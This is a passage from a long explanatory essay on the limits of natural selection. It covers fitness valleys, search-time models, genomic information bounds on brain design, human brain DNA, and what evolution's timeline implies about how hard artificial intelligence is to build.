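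Selection must have often reversed direction. If it had been this strong on hundreds of variants for tens of thousands of years, many variants would be fixed in one human population and absent from another. Geneticists have found only a handful, hardly more than drift would produce. In addition, about a third of the favoured variants in the study are newer versions of their genes, but they are some ten times older than they would be if selection had always favoured them at the present rate. Another third are the original versions, which must once have lost ground to newer ones.

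Akbari and colleagues suggest another explanation, that selection became stronger after people took up farming and began to live in larger groups. They found that selection on immune traits intensified in the Bronze Age, so both explanations may be partly right.

Many traits stay nearly constant because of stabilising selection, which favours individuals close to an optimum. A bird with wings that are too long or too short may be less likely to survive the winter, so selection removes both extremes in every generation and leaves the average where it was. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* calculates that when selection is strong enough to overcome drift, the average wanders only very slightly around the optimum, unless mutation keeps pushing it in one direction.

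A population under stabilising selection may have plenty of genetic variation and could respond quickly if the optimum moved, so its lack of change over a million years is not evidence that selection is weak. But a fast response to a new optimum cannot continue once the population reaches it. If the Illinois high-protein line kept changing at its average rate since 1915, its seeds would be entirely protein in about 330 more generations, which is impossible for a living seed.

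In 2011 Josef Uyeda and colleagues combined measurements of body size from living populations, fossils and comparisons between species. Body size changed quickly over short periods but stayed within a fairly narrow range for up to about a million years, and larger differences appeared only over longer intervals. Lasting change seems to require an optimum that moves a long way and stays there, which happens much less often than the small shifts that field biologists observe.

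*General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism* (Pagel, O’Donovan and Meade, 2022) examined how such change accumulated in mammals. Its model separates shifts in a trait's average from changes in evolvability, a group's ability to explore new forms. Both contributed substantially, and they rarely occurred together. Increases in evolvability greatly outnumbered decreases, and the model could account for even large, abrupt shifts as a series of small steps biased in one direction.

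## Which designs selection can reach

A population can adapt quickly and still never produce a particular design. Even the largest changes in mammals may have evolved in small steps, but each step had to be available at the time. Which designs a population can reach depends on the intermediate genotypes between its present genotype and those designs.

### Peaks and valleys

On a fitness landscape, two genotypes are neighbours if they differ by one mutation. A gene of 1,000 bases has 3,000 neighbours, because each base can change into three others. A genotype is a local peak if all its neighbours are less fit, and a valley is the less fit ground between peaks. The simplest landscapes have no valleys. *Recombination and peak jumping* calls a landscape smooth if fitness rises at every step along every shortest route to the peak.

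RNA has a simple example of a fitness valley. The molecule keeps its shape because G bases pair with C bases, and A with U. Turning a G–C pair into a C–G pair takes two mutations, and the bases no longer fit together if only one of them has happened.

Natural selection cannot dismantle a working design to build a better one, as an engineer can, because the frequency of a variant depends on how its carriers are doing now. A mutation that lowers fitness by 1% tends to become rarer even if it is the only route to another that would raise fitness by 50%. The same limit applies to selection on the mutation rate, because most mutations do immediate harm, while the useful ones may help only much later. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* reports that on fitness landscapes with many peaks, selection typically drove the mutation rate to a low value that hindered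 later adaptation.

### Waiting for two mutations

Populations do sometimes cross fitness valleys. According to *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, Kimura was the first to study the basic case, in which two genes start as A and B and can mutate to A′ and B′. Suppose there is no recombination, each mutation has a one in 100 million chance of occurring per birth, and either mutation alone lowers fitness by 1% while the two together raise it by 3%.

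In a large population, neither harmful mutation ever takes over, but a few individuals always carry one. A line of carriers that shrinks by 1% per generation has about 100 members in total before it dies out. Each member has a chance of 10⁻⁸ of gaining the missing mutation, and a double mutant then has about a 6% chance of spreading. A new single mutant therefore leads to success with a probability of 100 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.06, or 6 × 10⁻⁸. Either mutation can come first, so a population of N produces 2Nμ single mutants per generation, and the average wait is

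δ/(4Nμ²s) generations,

where δ is the harm done by one mutation and s is the advantage of the pair. Biologists call this route stochastic tunnelling, because the population as a whole never enters the valley.

A very small population can cross in another way, by acquiring the mutations one at a time. In a population of 100, a new single mutant has a 0.32% chance of taking over by drift, about a third of the chance for a neutral variant. Two such mutants appear per million generations, so one takes over after about 160 million generations. The other mutation must then arise and spread before the first one reverts.

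| Population | Wait for one mutation with a 3% advantage (generations) | Wait for the pair (generations) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 million | about 220 million |
| 10,000 | 170,000 | 83 billion |
| 1 million | 1,700 | 830 million |
| 1 billion | 2 | 830,000 |

The population of 10,000 does worst because it is too large for drift to fix a harmful mutation and too small to produce double mutants often. For bacteria that divide once an hour, 830,000 generations take about 95 years, but at one generation a year, 83 billion generations would take six times the age of the universe. Simulations in *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* show the same two routes, with tunnelling always faster in populations of thousands of cells or more.

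The wait depends heavily on the depth of the valley. If each mutation is harmless alone, a population of a million waits about 1.4 million generations instead of 830 million, because neutral lineages occasionally grow large before they die out. Free recombination makes crossing harder, because a rare double mutant nearly always mates with an AB individual, and mixing their genes halves the number of intact pairs each generation. The pair can therefore spread from a single copy only if it more than doubles fitness.

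Most populations can also improve without crossing a valley. In a population of a million, a particular mutation with a 1% advantage takes about 5,000 generations to arise and survive, so an uphill step usually comes first and may lead away from the valley. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* models both routes and points out that the outcome also depends on how many valleys are available. A gene of 1,000 bases has 3,000 single mutants but about 4.5 million double mutants, so some crossings may happen even if any given one is very unlikely.

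Many functions also tolerate imperfect designs, so they need fewer mutations. *Waiting for regulatory sequences to appear* considers short DNA sequences that control when genes are active. A stretch of about 1,000 random bases contains, on average, four places that match a given eight-letter sequence at six letters. One mutation can turn such a place into a seven-letter match, and the calculated wait for that mutation is about 61,560 years. Since a neutral mutation would have to arise more than 100 times before it became fixed, the wait could rise to 6 million years, though another correction could shorten it by a similar factor.

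### How long a search takes

Longer designs raise the same problem on a larger scale. Several models estimate how the time needed to find a design grows with its length. Their estimates differ enormously because they are based on different assumptions about how much a half-finished design adds to fitness.

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, were answering people who claim that there has been too little time for complex species to evolve. They compared evolution to guessing a word of L letters from an alphabet of K letters. If every round starts afresh, finding the word takes K^L rounds on average. But if each correct letter stays in place, only a fraction (1 − 1/K)^r of the letters are still wrong after r rounds, and the search takes about

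ln(L)/ln(K/(K − 1)) rounds.

An alphabet of 40 letters allows about 10^32,000 possible words of 20,000 letters, yet this formula gives about 390 rounds. Doubling the word's length adds only 27 rounds.

The 20,000 letters stand for genes. Wilf and Ewens estimated that a population with a million births a year produces 250 new mutations per gene each year, and they guessed that one in 10,000 is an improvement. That makes one improvement per gene every 40 years, so a round lasts a year. The search would then take four centuries, but this is too short an estimate for rebuilding a genome because it assumes that every improvement survives drift. If only 6% survive, the search takes about 7,000 years, not counting the time they need to spread. The model refutes the argument that evolution must find a whole design in one attempt. Its more serious limitation is that it assumes a smooth landscape,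 in which each correct letter is useful whatever the other letters are.

*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) makes nearly the opposite assumption. In its main model, selection doesn't guide a population towards a new function until its DNA sequence is close enough to a target. A random sequence matches the target at a quarter of its bases on average. Once a sequence matches at more than a quarter, random mutations tend to reduce the match, because every change to a correct base makes it wrong, while only one in three changes to a wrong base corrects it.

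Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the search time then grows exponentially with sequence length, unless the target is so broad that typical random sequences already qualify. If a sequence works when at least half its bases are right, about one random sequence in 15 million qualifies at a length of 100 bases, but only one in 10^64 at 1,000 bases. Bacteria that divided every 20 or 30 minutes since life began would have had fewer than 10^14 generations. Running many independent searches doesn't solve the problem when they start far from the target, and recombination shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the length.

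Their proposed solution is to start near the target again and again. Gene duplication might keep producing copies that need only two particular changes out of 3,000 possible ones. The chance that a copy makes those two changes before any others is one in 4.5 million. Nearly all copies drift away from the target, but a population that keeps producing new ones will eventually reach it. The starting point has to be very close, because the chance falls to one in 2 × 10^15 if a copy needs five changes.

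A route that is uphill all the way can also be too long for selection to complete. Wright wrote in 1932 that selection would easily carry a species to the nearest peak (quoted in Artem Kaznatcheev's slides for CompSoc). *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) disputes this. Suppose that three genes each have versions 0 and 1, and that fitness rises along the route 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each step changes one gene and raises fitness, but the route takes seven steps to reach a peak that is only one mutation from the start. A similar route through 50 genes has about 10^15 steps.

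A lucky mutation from 000 to 100 would skip the route. But Kaznatcheev's earlier preprint, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), describes single-peaked landscapes whose peak a population cannot find in a feasible time if useful mutations spread one after another. No pair of mutations on these landscapes is harmful separately and useful together, so valleys do not cause the delay. If certain search problems have no fast solution, as computer scientists believe, some landscapes where each gene interacts with just two others are hard for every possible form of evolution.

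These results concern the worst cases, and Kaznatcheev says that how common hard landscapes are in nature is an open empirical question. A population on a hard landscape keeps improving, which he sees as a way for evolution to continue indefinitely. Lenski's bacteria were still improving after 50,000 generations. A hard landscape could explain this, but so could a large supply of small useful mutations.

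In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant treated evolution as a restricted form of machine learning. In his theory, a genome is a rule for responding to circumstances, and selection depends on how well the rule performs on average, so evolution can learn less than a learner who sees individual cases. Suppose an animal should respond only when an odd number of 20 random signals are present. A genome that takes account of only 19 of them will be right exactly half the time, no better than guessing, so selection cannot favour it. A mathematician who knew what kind of rule to look for could work out the rule from a few dozen cases.

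### Sex as a learning algorithm

*Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) drew a more favourable comparison by showing that sexual populations under weak selection follow the multiplicative weights update algorithm.

*A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* explains the algorithm with the example of an investor who takes daily advice from several experts. The investor gives each expert a weight, multiplies it by 1.01 when the expert is right and by 0.99 when wrong, and rescales the weights so they add up to one. After 1,000 days, an expert who is right 60% of the time has about seven times the weight of one who is right half the time. In the long run, the investor does about as well as someone who followed the best expert from the start.

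Chastain and colleagues treat each gene as a player in a game and its variants as the player's options. All the players receive the same payoff, which is the organism's fitness. If a variant has frequency x, its frequency in the next generation is

x′ = x × w/w̄,

where w is its average fitness across the partners it now meets and w̄ is the population's average. This is the ordinary equation for selection, and it is also the investor's rule, with frequencies as weights. Their working paper, *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), concludes that sex favours variants that work well with many partners over those that excel in one combination.

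The algorithm has solved a wide range of computing problems. Christos Papadimitriou, one of the team, called it "amazingly effective" in *When genes play games* (2014), and thought that its presence in nature made evolution's success easier to understand. He also believed that part of the role of sex is to carry out the algorithm, but he had not proved this, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of Life* (2014).

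The guarantee is weak because a second-best combination can satisfy it. Suppose that A with B has a fitness of 1.02, A′ with B′ has 1.03, and the mixed pairs have 1.00. If A′ and B′ each start at 30%, A′ has an average fitness of 1.009 and A has 1.014, so A spreads. B spreads for the same reason, and the population ends up with A and B. Changing either gene alone would then lower fitness, so the guarantee holds. A′ and B′ are certain to take over if both start above 40%, and certain to be lost if both start below. If only one starts above 40%, the result depends on the exact frequencies.

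Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, make this objection in general form. They found that the original proof wrongly assumed that variants of different genes stay statistically independent, and they showed that a version of the correspondence holds without assuming either independence or weak selection. But they concluded that the outcome can be as bad as the worst local peak. In their simulations of two genes with eight and five variants, most populations did not reach the best combination. Stronger selection made populations settle sooner but did not improve the results.

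Asexual populations also follow multiplicative weights, with whole genomes as the options, so the algorithm alone cannot explain the advantage of sex. Chastain and colleagues left out mutation, so their process can only change the frequencies of variants the population already has, just as the investor can only choose among the experts on the list.

The 2012 paper also suggested that sex might preserve diversity, because the game has many equilibria in which several variants coexist. Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) proved in *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* that, with two genes, almost every starting point leads to a single genotype instead. The mixed equilibria are unstable. In the example above, A′ and B′ must be at exactly 40%, and almost any small change sends the population towards one genotype or the other.

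### Reused parts and learned skills

Gene duplication can remove a fitness valley as well as shorten a search. While one copy of a gene keeps doing its job, the other can collect mutations that would otherwise be harmful. *The Cosmic Zoo* cites the biologist François Jacob's description of evolution as a tinkerer that adapts existing structures to new uses by small changes.

Reuse can also produce parts that depend on each other completely. In *The Wonder of Evolution*, Yudkowsky describes how this usually happens. Part A is useful alone, B evolves as an addition to it, and A then changes into a form that needs B. His example is DNA and proteins, which now depend on each other. RNA can do the work of both, though less well, and probably came first.

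Learning during an animal's life can make an isolated peak easier to find, which is known as the Baldwin effect. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it in a simulation in 1987. Each of their 1,000 simulated animals had 20 connections in its brain, and only one of the roughly one million possible combinations of settings was useful. Genes fixed about half the connections, rightly or wrongly, and the animal had 1,000 tries to set the rest by trial and error. Animals that found the right combination sooner had more offspring.

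Without learning, an animal with 19 correct connections would do no better than one with none, so selection could not favour animals that were closer to the right design. With learning, an animal that has ten correct connections and ten open ones has 1,024 settings to try, and about a 62% chance of finding the right one. With only five open connections, it is almost certain to find the right setting, and finds it much sooner. Each additional correct inborn connection is therefore an advantage, as long as the remaining connections are open to learning. Over the generations, wrong connections disappeared and correct inborn ones became more common.

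The animals never passed on what they had learned. The benefit came from selection among genes that made learning easier, and this selection weakened once animals could learn the remaining connections quickly. The simulation also works only if an animal can recognise the right setting and keep it, and if that setting stays the same for many generations. Learning does not always simplify the landscape. Kaznatcheev's candidates for hard landscapes include those of organisms for which learning itself reduces fitness.

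### A student's hour and a billion years

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky recalls the biologist Cynthia Kenyon saying at a dinner that a single graduate student can achieve in an hour what evolution "could not do in a billion years". He gives no example, and whether the remark is true depends on the task.

Selection has almost no chance of reaching some designs that a person could easily make. Suppose a useful protein needs ten particular changes to a gene, and each reduces fitness by 1% until all ten are present. At the mutation rate used above, about one newborn cell in 10^61 would complete the set. If Earth has 10^30 bacteria that divide once an hour, there would be about 10^43 births in a billion years, so the chance that any cell completes the set is about one in 10^18. A student who knows the sequence could order the DNA within an hour.

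If each of the ten changes instead gave a 3% advantage as it arose, a billion bacteria could fix them one after another in about 14,000 generations, or less than two years. The student's advantage is being able to make all the changes at once, whether or not each one is useful on its own.

The student must also know which ten changes to make. When chemists lack such knowledge, they often use selection instead, as Gianni and colleagues did to find their small RNA-copying ribozyme among trillions of random sequences. Yudkowsky concedes that people cannot build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly.

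He also points out that biologists know of only three times a freely rotating wheel has evolved. Two are molecular, the motor that turns a bacterium's tail and an enzyme that supplies cells with energy, and he could not recall the third. Animals may lack wheels and axles because fitness valleys kept selection from reaching them, or because wheels are of little use without roads.

Aaronson writes in *The SuperScott and Morgan Freeman FAQ* that no mathematical theory yet explains why four billion years is a reasonable time for complex life to evolve but 40 million is not. Without such a theory, we can test Kenyon's figure of a billion years only against designs whose intermediate steps biologists know.

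## How much of the brain selection can have specified

Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about seven million years ago. If selection can add only a limited number of bits per generation, the number of generations since then limits how much new design it can have added to the human brain. Some authors have concluded from this that the inherited part of human intelligence must be fairly compact.

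### A page of new design

Worden, in *The Evolution of Language from Social Intelligence*, made this calculation for language. At 20 years per generation, seven million years is 350,000 generations. He allowed the brain at most 0.1 bits per generation, which gives 35,000 bits, and rounded this to 5,000 bytes, or about one page of text. He thought the inherited design of the whole brain came to at least 100 kilobytes, so no more than about 5% of it could be new since the split.

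Worden had built computer models of language, and he thought a page was far too little to specify grammar, speech, understanding and the ability to learn all three. He concluded that language must have grown out of something primates already had, and proposed social intelligence. When researchers played the call of a young vervet monkey from a hidden loudspeaker, other females looked at its mother, often before she reacted. They evidently knew who was calling and whose infant it was. Worden argued that such knowledge has the same structure as the meaning of a sentence. He thought the human brain differs from a chimpanzee's mainly in having more circuits, few of which work differently.

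In 2022 Worden also used the limit against a theory of Noam Chomsky and others, in which a sudden genetic change within the last 200,000 years let people build sentences of unlimited complexity. He supposed that the change needed 24 bits and that the population was about 10,000, or 2¹³. The chance that it would appear in someone was then 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴, or one in 2,000. He rejected the theory on the grounds that events with a chance below one in a billion can be ignored, but one in 2,000 is far above that threshold. If each newborn is a fresh trial, about four such people would have appeared in 200,000 years. In his earlier paper, Worden had allowed up to 40 bits from a single lucky mutation.

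### The same calculation at 600 bits

Worden's estimate of a page of text depends mostly on the rate he chose. The table repeats the calculation with 25 years per generation, or 280,000 generations. One bit per generation is his limit for couples with four offspring, and 600 bits per generation is the general bound of Hledík and colleagues for their hypothetical population of 10,000. The last column shows the brain's share, taken as a tenth of the total. Worden offered that fraction in 2022 only as an illustration.

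| Limit for the whole species | Total since the split | Brain's share, at a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per generation | 35 kilobytes | 3.5 kilobytes |
| 600 bits per generation | 21 megabytes | 2.1 megabytes |

At Worden's 5,000 bytes per page, the brain's share would fill either less than a page or a 420-page book. Estimates of the split range from five to eight million years ago, and estimates of a human generation from 20 to 29 years. Together these ranges matter much less, changing the result by little more than a factor of two.

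Both rates are ceilings, so neither row is an estimate of what selection did. The 600-bit ceiling assumes a plausible population size. Worden, in *The evolution of language by sexual selection*, reports that genetic data suggest about 10,000 breeding individuals for most of the last 2.5 million years. But mutation would need far more than 280,000 generations to supply the variants for a gain that large. If the low ceiling is right, the human brain must contain little new design. The same may be true under the high ceiling, but the speed of selection would not be evidence for it.

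The genomes themselves give a better limit. They are 99% similar, according to UCSF's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (2025), so about 30 million of 3 billion bases differ, and perhaps half of those changed in our own line. Listing each change takes about 11 bits, nine for its position and two for the new base, so the full list for our line would fill 20 megabytes. Most of the changes probably did nothing. If the 8% of the genome that selection protects changed as fast as the rest, its share would be 1.6 megabytes for the entire body. This estimate leaves out inserted, deleted and duplicated DNA, and protected DNA changes more slowly than the rest. Even so, the 21-megabyte ceiling is too high to be informative, while Worden's 3.5 kilobytes would cover only about 2,600 changes out of more than a million.

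Worden also argues from proportions that at most a few percent of the human brain's design is specifically human. Animals have had brains for over 500 million years, or some 100 million generations, so at 0.1 bits per generation no brain could have gained more than 10 million bits. The human brain has been expanding quickly for only two million years, less than 1% of that time. The argument works at any rate of gain, provided that the rate was steady, but a limit on the rate doesn't make it steady. If other animals' brains mostly evolved at rates far below the limit while our ancestors' came close to it, the human share could be much larger.

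### From few bits to a simple design

Yudkowsky's argument was about the brain's whole design rather than its recent additions. In a comment on *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, he accepted that a working brain has billions of neurons that serve a function, and that its complexity grows through experience of the world. But he argued that the "core learning algorithms" it starts with must fit into 25 megabytes, his limit for all the meaningful DNA in the genome.

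That limit failed in simulations, but measurements of the genome lead to a similar conclusion, which doesn't depend on how fast selection works. Selection protects about 63 megabytes of the human genome's 750. Whatever people inherit through their DNA about how to learn has to fit into that space, along with instructions for the liver and the immune system.

However, a design can need a long description even if selection supplied only a few bits. Suppose an engineer generates 1,024 random circuits, each described by 1,000 bits, and keeps the best one. The choice supplies ten bits, but writing down the chosen circuit still takes about 1,000. Similarly, the programmer's few choices may not be enough to rebuild the program that Aaronson described to Yudkowsky. An evolved brain could also contain many arbitrary details that selection never picked individually but that the rest of the design now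 relies on.

DNA is also an incomplete description, because it does nothing without a cell to read it. For example, it specifies the order of the amino acids in a protein, but physics determines how the protein folds. Someone who wanted to build a brain from the 63 megabytes would also need a fertilised egg or a very good simulation of one. This matters less for the comparison with chimpanzees, whose cells work in almost the same way as ours.

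Learning adds much more. People can know up to 50,000 words, and matching their sounds to their meanings takes about 700,000 bits, or 88 kilobytes. That is 25 times what the low ceiling allows for all the new design in the human brain. None of those pairings is in the genes, since a child learns whichever language is spoken nearby. *No Speed Limit For Evolution* criticises Worden for ignoring such cultural inheritance. His limit applies only to genes, so the criticism doesn't affect his arithmetic, but it does mean that a small genetic difference need not imply a small difference in what adults can do.

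Worden's limit can serve as an argument for learning. *The Requirement for Cognition, in an Equation* (2024) considers how animals come to know the probabilities they need, such as how often a rustle in the grass means a predator. Genes can supply this knowledge, but if evolution improves it by less than one bit per generation, it will be accurate only where conditions stay the same for a very long time. Animals have to learn where conditions change faster.

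### The genomic bottleneck

*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (Zador, 2019) reached a similar conclusion by comparing the information in the genome with the information needed to wire a brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections. Naming the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, some 600,000 times too few. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

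*Lost in translation* uses a lower estimate of 10¹⁴ bits, one for each connection, but the genome is still about 17,000 times too small to hold that much information. Much of the brain's detailed organisation therefore cannot be identical from one person to the next. By contrast, the genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold 200 million bits, and a table of every possible connection between its 302 neurons needs only about 90,000.

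Zador concludes that the genomes of larger animals must contain rules for wiring a brain rather than a wiring diagram. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is equally short for a hundred neurons or a billion. That rule produces only a grid, though, and the elaborate abilities animals are born with require more complex wiring. Different species of deer mouse dig different kinds of burrow, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. In other cases, genes provide a framework that experience fills in. Rats, for example, are born with a tendency to form a mental map of their surroundings, but each rat has to learn its own map.

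Sixty-three megabytes is tiny compared with the brain's wiring diagram, which is strong evidence that genes do not list the connections one by one. The small size is weaker evidence that the rules for making those connections are simple, because 63 megabytes of text would fill more than 12,000 pages.

### Networks grown from a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules could produce an artificial neural network that works without training (*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, 2024). An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training normally sets each strength separately.

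In these experiments, a much smaller network represented the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label of ones and zeros, somewhat like the molecules on the surface of a real neuron. The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strongly to connect them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections as closely as possible. They used this approximation as the starting point for the next round. They repeated the process 500 times for a task of recognising handwritten digits.

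They then measured how well the large network performed as soon as the small one had generated it. The compression ratio is the number of adjustable values in the large network divided by the number in the small one.

| Task | Compression | Score before any training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
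| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| The video game BeamRider | about 3,500-fold | close to the trained level | – |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | close to the trained level | – |

Guessing would score 10% on the first three rows. When the team shuffled the generated connections for the digit task, the score fell to 10%, so the small network had captured which neurons to connect, not just how strong the connections tend to be.

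The ratios vary widely, and they partly reflect how many unnecessary connections the original networks had. Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often delete 90% of a network's connections with little loss. Real brains would also need far more compression, which the team estimates at 100,000-fold to a million-fold for the human cortex. Their method could in principle achieve this, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label. But they did not test whether a network that large would still work. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports somewhat encouraging results for networks with feedback loops. The compressed versions performed as well as ordinary ones, and their advantage grew with the difficulty of the task.

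Zador had suggested that a small genome might help by keeping general rules and discarding details. The results were mixed. A network compressed on handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. On the photographs, compressed networks performed better at the start but did not learn faster. Compression on the photographs also helped with a new task, reading house numbers, but only when the researchers transferred just the first layer or two, which detect simple visual features. The cheetah ran normally with a compressed network, while with uncompressed ones it often tumbled or slid on its back. It also adapted faster with a compressed network when the researchers raised gravity by 50%.

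The experiments show that compact descriptions of working networks exist, at least for these tasks, but not that selection could find them. The small network received a correction for each connection it got wrong, whereas selection acts only on how many offspring an animal leaves. The method also fed what the large network learned directly into the next generation's genome, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. It therefore reproduces the limit on the genome's capacity but not the limit on how much information selection can supply in each generation, on which Worden's argument depends.

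### Changes in human brain DNA

Genetic comparisons are better evidence than Worden's speed limit for his view that the brain's design is largely unchanged. Human and mouse brains have very similar types of cell, according to the Allen Institute's *Sped-up evolution may have molded the human brain by slowing neuron growth* (2021). Zador adds that the neocortex, the part of the brain most closely linked with human intelligence, already had its basic organisation about 100 million years ago, and that no one has found a fundamentally new principle in the human version.

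Small genetic changes can also have large effects on an existing design. Human accelerated regions are stretches of DNA that have changed about ten times as fast in our line as expected from other mammals. Researchers have found about 2,700, and at least 250 seem to control the activity of genes in the developing brain. One of them, HARE5, differs between humans and chimpanzees by only 16 bases, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Only a few genes separate human and animal intelligence*. Yong (2015) reports in *Fast-Evolving Human DNA Leads to Bigger-Brained Mice* that mice given the human version grew bigger brains. Listing all 16 changes takes 22 bytes, at 11 bits per change.

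The UCSF announcement says that these regions account for much of the 1% difference between the two genomes. That can't be right if HARE5 is at all typical. At 16 changes each, 2,700 regions would contain about 43,000 changes, or roughly 0.1% of the 30 million differences. The study described in the announcement did find an effect on neurons grown in the laboratory, where the human ones sprouted multiple neurites, the projections that neurons use to connect.

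Other candidates are whole genes or parts of genes. *Did two pulses of evolution supercharge human cognition?* lists several, including a partly duplicated gene called ARHGAP11B, which is active when neurons form, and a protein segment called DUF1220, which has more than 250 copies in humans but fewer than 130 in other apes. Our ancestors also lost the use of some genes, such as CMAH about 2.2 million years ago, which may have freed brain tissue from an old constraint. Some of these candidates have not held up, and the importance of the accelerated regions is still uncertain.

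Older studies reached different conclusions about whether brain genes evolved unusually fast. Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace* reports that the evolution of genes active in the human brain had slowed down, while the Howard Hughes Medical Institute announced that the evolution of genes controlling the brain's size and complexity had sped up. Both can be true, because thousands of genes are active in the brain and only a few control its size.

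Dating the important changes is harder. Ilan Libedinsky and colleagues estimated the ages of more than 60,000 variants linked to differences among living people. The ages clustered around 1.1 million and 55,000 years, and genes with many recent changes were more often linked to the brain and cognition. They suggested that the brain had evolved in two bursts. *Did two pulses of evolution supercharge human cognition?* explains why the recent burst is doubtful. Most variants in any population are young, even those with no effect, because chance removes most variants before they get old. The variants linked to traits were older than average, probably because such studies tend to miss rare variants and because selection removes harmful ones. The result for the neocortex rested on only 130 variants.

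Only genetic changes that everyone carries can explain what all people share, and comparisons with Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA show that very few of those changes are unique to modern humans. The gene ARHGAP11B, for example, was present in all three groups. A large, entirely new genetic design is therefore unlikely to have arisen in the last few hundred thousand years, whatever the speed limit is. Ability could still have changed substantially over that time, because selection can shift a trait a long way by making many existing variants slightly more common, without any of them reaching everyone.

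## Evolution as evidence on how hard intelligence is to build

Natural selection took about four billion years to produce human intelligence, without foresight. Some writers conclude that engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to build it much faster. Others have estimated how much computation evolution used and treat that as an upper limit on what engineers will need. Both inferences depend on how well selection optimises and on whether intelligence evolved on Earth through unusual luck.

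### From evolved brains to built ones

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people managed it, and engineers surpassed these animals within a few decades of the first successful aeroplanes. Moravec thought that computers were about a million times too slow to match the human brain, much as early engines had been too weak for flight, and that this gap could close in ten years.

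He also proposed, as a general rule, that it is not impossibly difficult to design something as good as what selection has produced, and that nature contains no device too difficult for our technology. The second claim is false at present, since nature contains butterflies and nobody can build one. To accept the first, we need some reason to think that engineers search at least as well as selection does.

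Moravec's reason was that evolution and engineers can both build complex things in stages. Suppose a design has 20 parts, each with ten possible forms. Trying every combination takes 10^20 attempts. If the parts can be perfected in five separate groups of four, each group takes 10,000 attempts, for a total of 50,000. But selection can use this shortcut only if each group improves fitness by itself, and engineers can use it only if they can test each group. A brain might meet one condition but not the other.

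Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, used evolution's timetable to gauge how hard intelligence is to build. By his dates, evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to worms, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach humans. Technology had taken 30 years to get from electronic switches to computers and 30 more to reach "semi-intelligent" machines, so he expected truly smart ones by 2010, but they did not arrive by then. The three stages need not be equally hard for engineers just because each took evolution about the same time.

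Others doubted that speed was the main obstacle. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) argues that the computers of the time might be enough to build intelligence with the right program, and that even a billion times more processing power might not help enough without new ideas.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument into premises:

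1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without a miracle.
2. If evolution did this, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, unless something stops them, people will produce human-level AI before long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries, though he thought it would more likely than not happen before 2100. He added "mechanically and without a miracle" to make clear that anyone who thinks evolution needed divine help, a process machines cannot copy, or extraordinary luck must reject the first premise.

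Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found two claims in the second premise. One is that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce, since evolution produced it. The other is that a task that was not extremely hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers. Support for the claim about engineers has to come from outside biology, for example from their record on other problems. Someone confident enough in engineers would not need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution could not.

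### A poor search and an unknown problem

Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* claims that natural selection is slow and short-sighted. If that is right, the billions of years it took to produce intelligence do not show that a designer would need nearly as long, because the length of a search depends on the searcher as well as the problem.

Natural selection also favours intelligence only when it increases fitness. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain can lower an animal's fitness because it uses more energy and often takes longer to mature. In a very dangerous environment, most animals die before they can benefit from learning. Much selection acted on other traits, such as immune defences against parasites that kept evolving. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, whereas an engineer would stop trying them. An engineer could also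 reward each small improvement in intelligence by setting a series of gradually harder tests.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that our ancestors' intelligence kept rising under roughly steady selection, with no sign that each gain was much harder than the last. But it is uncertain how steady the selection was, since ancient DNA suggests that selection on humans often changed direction.

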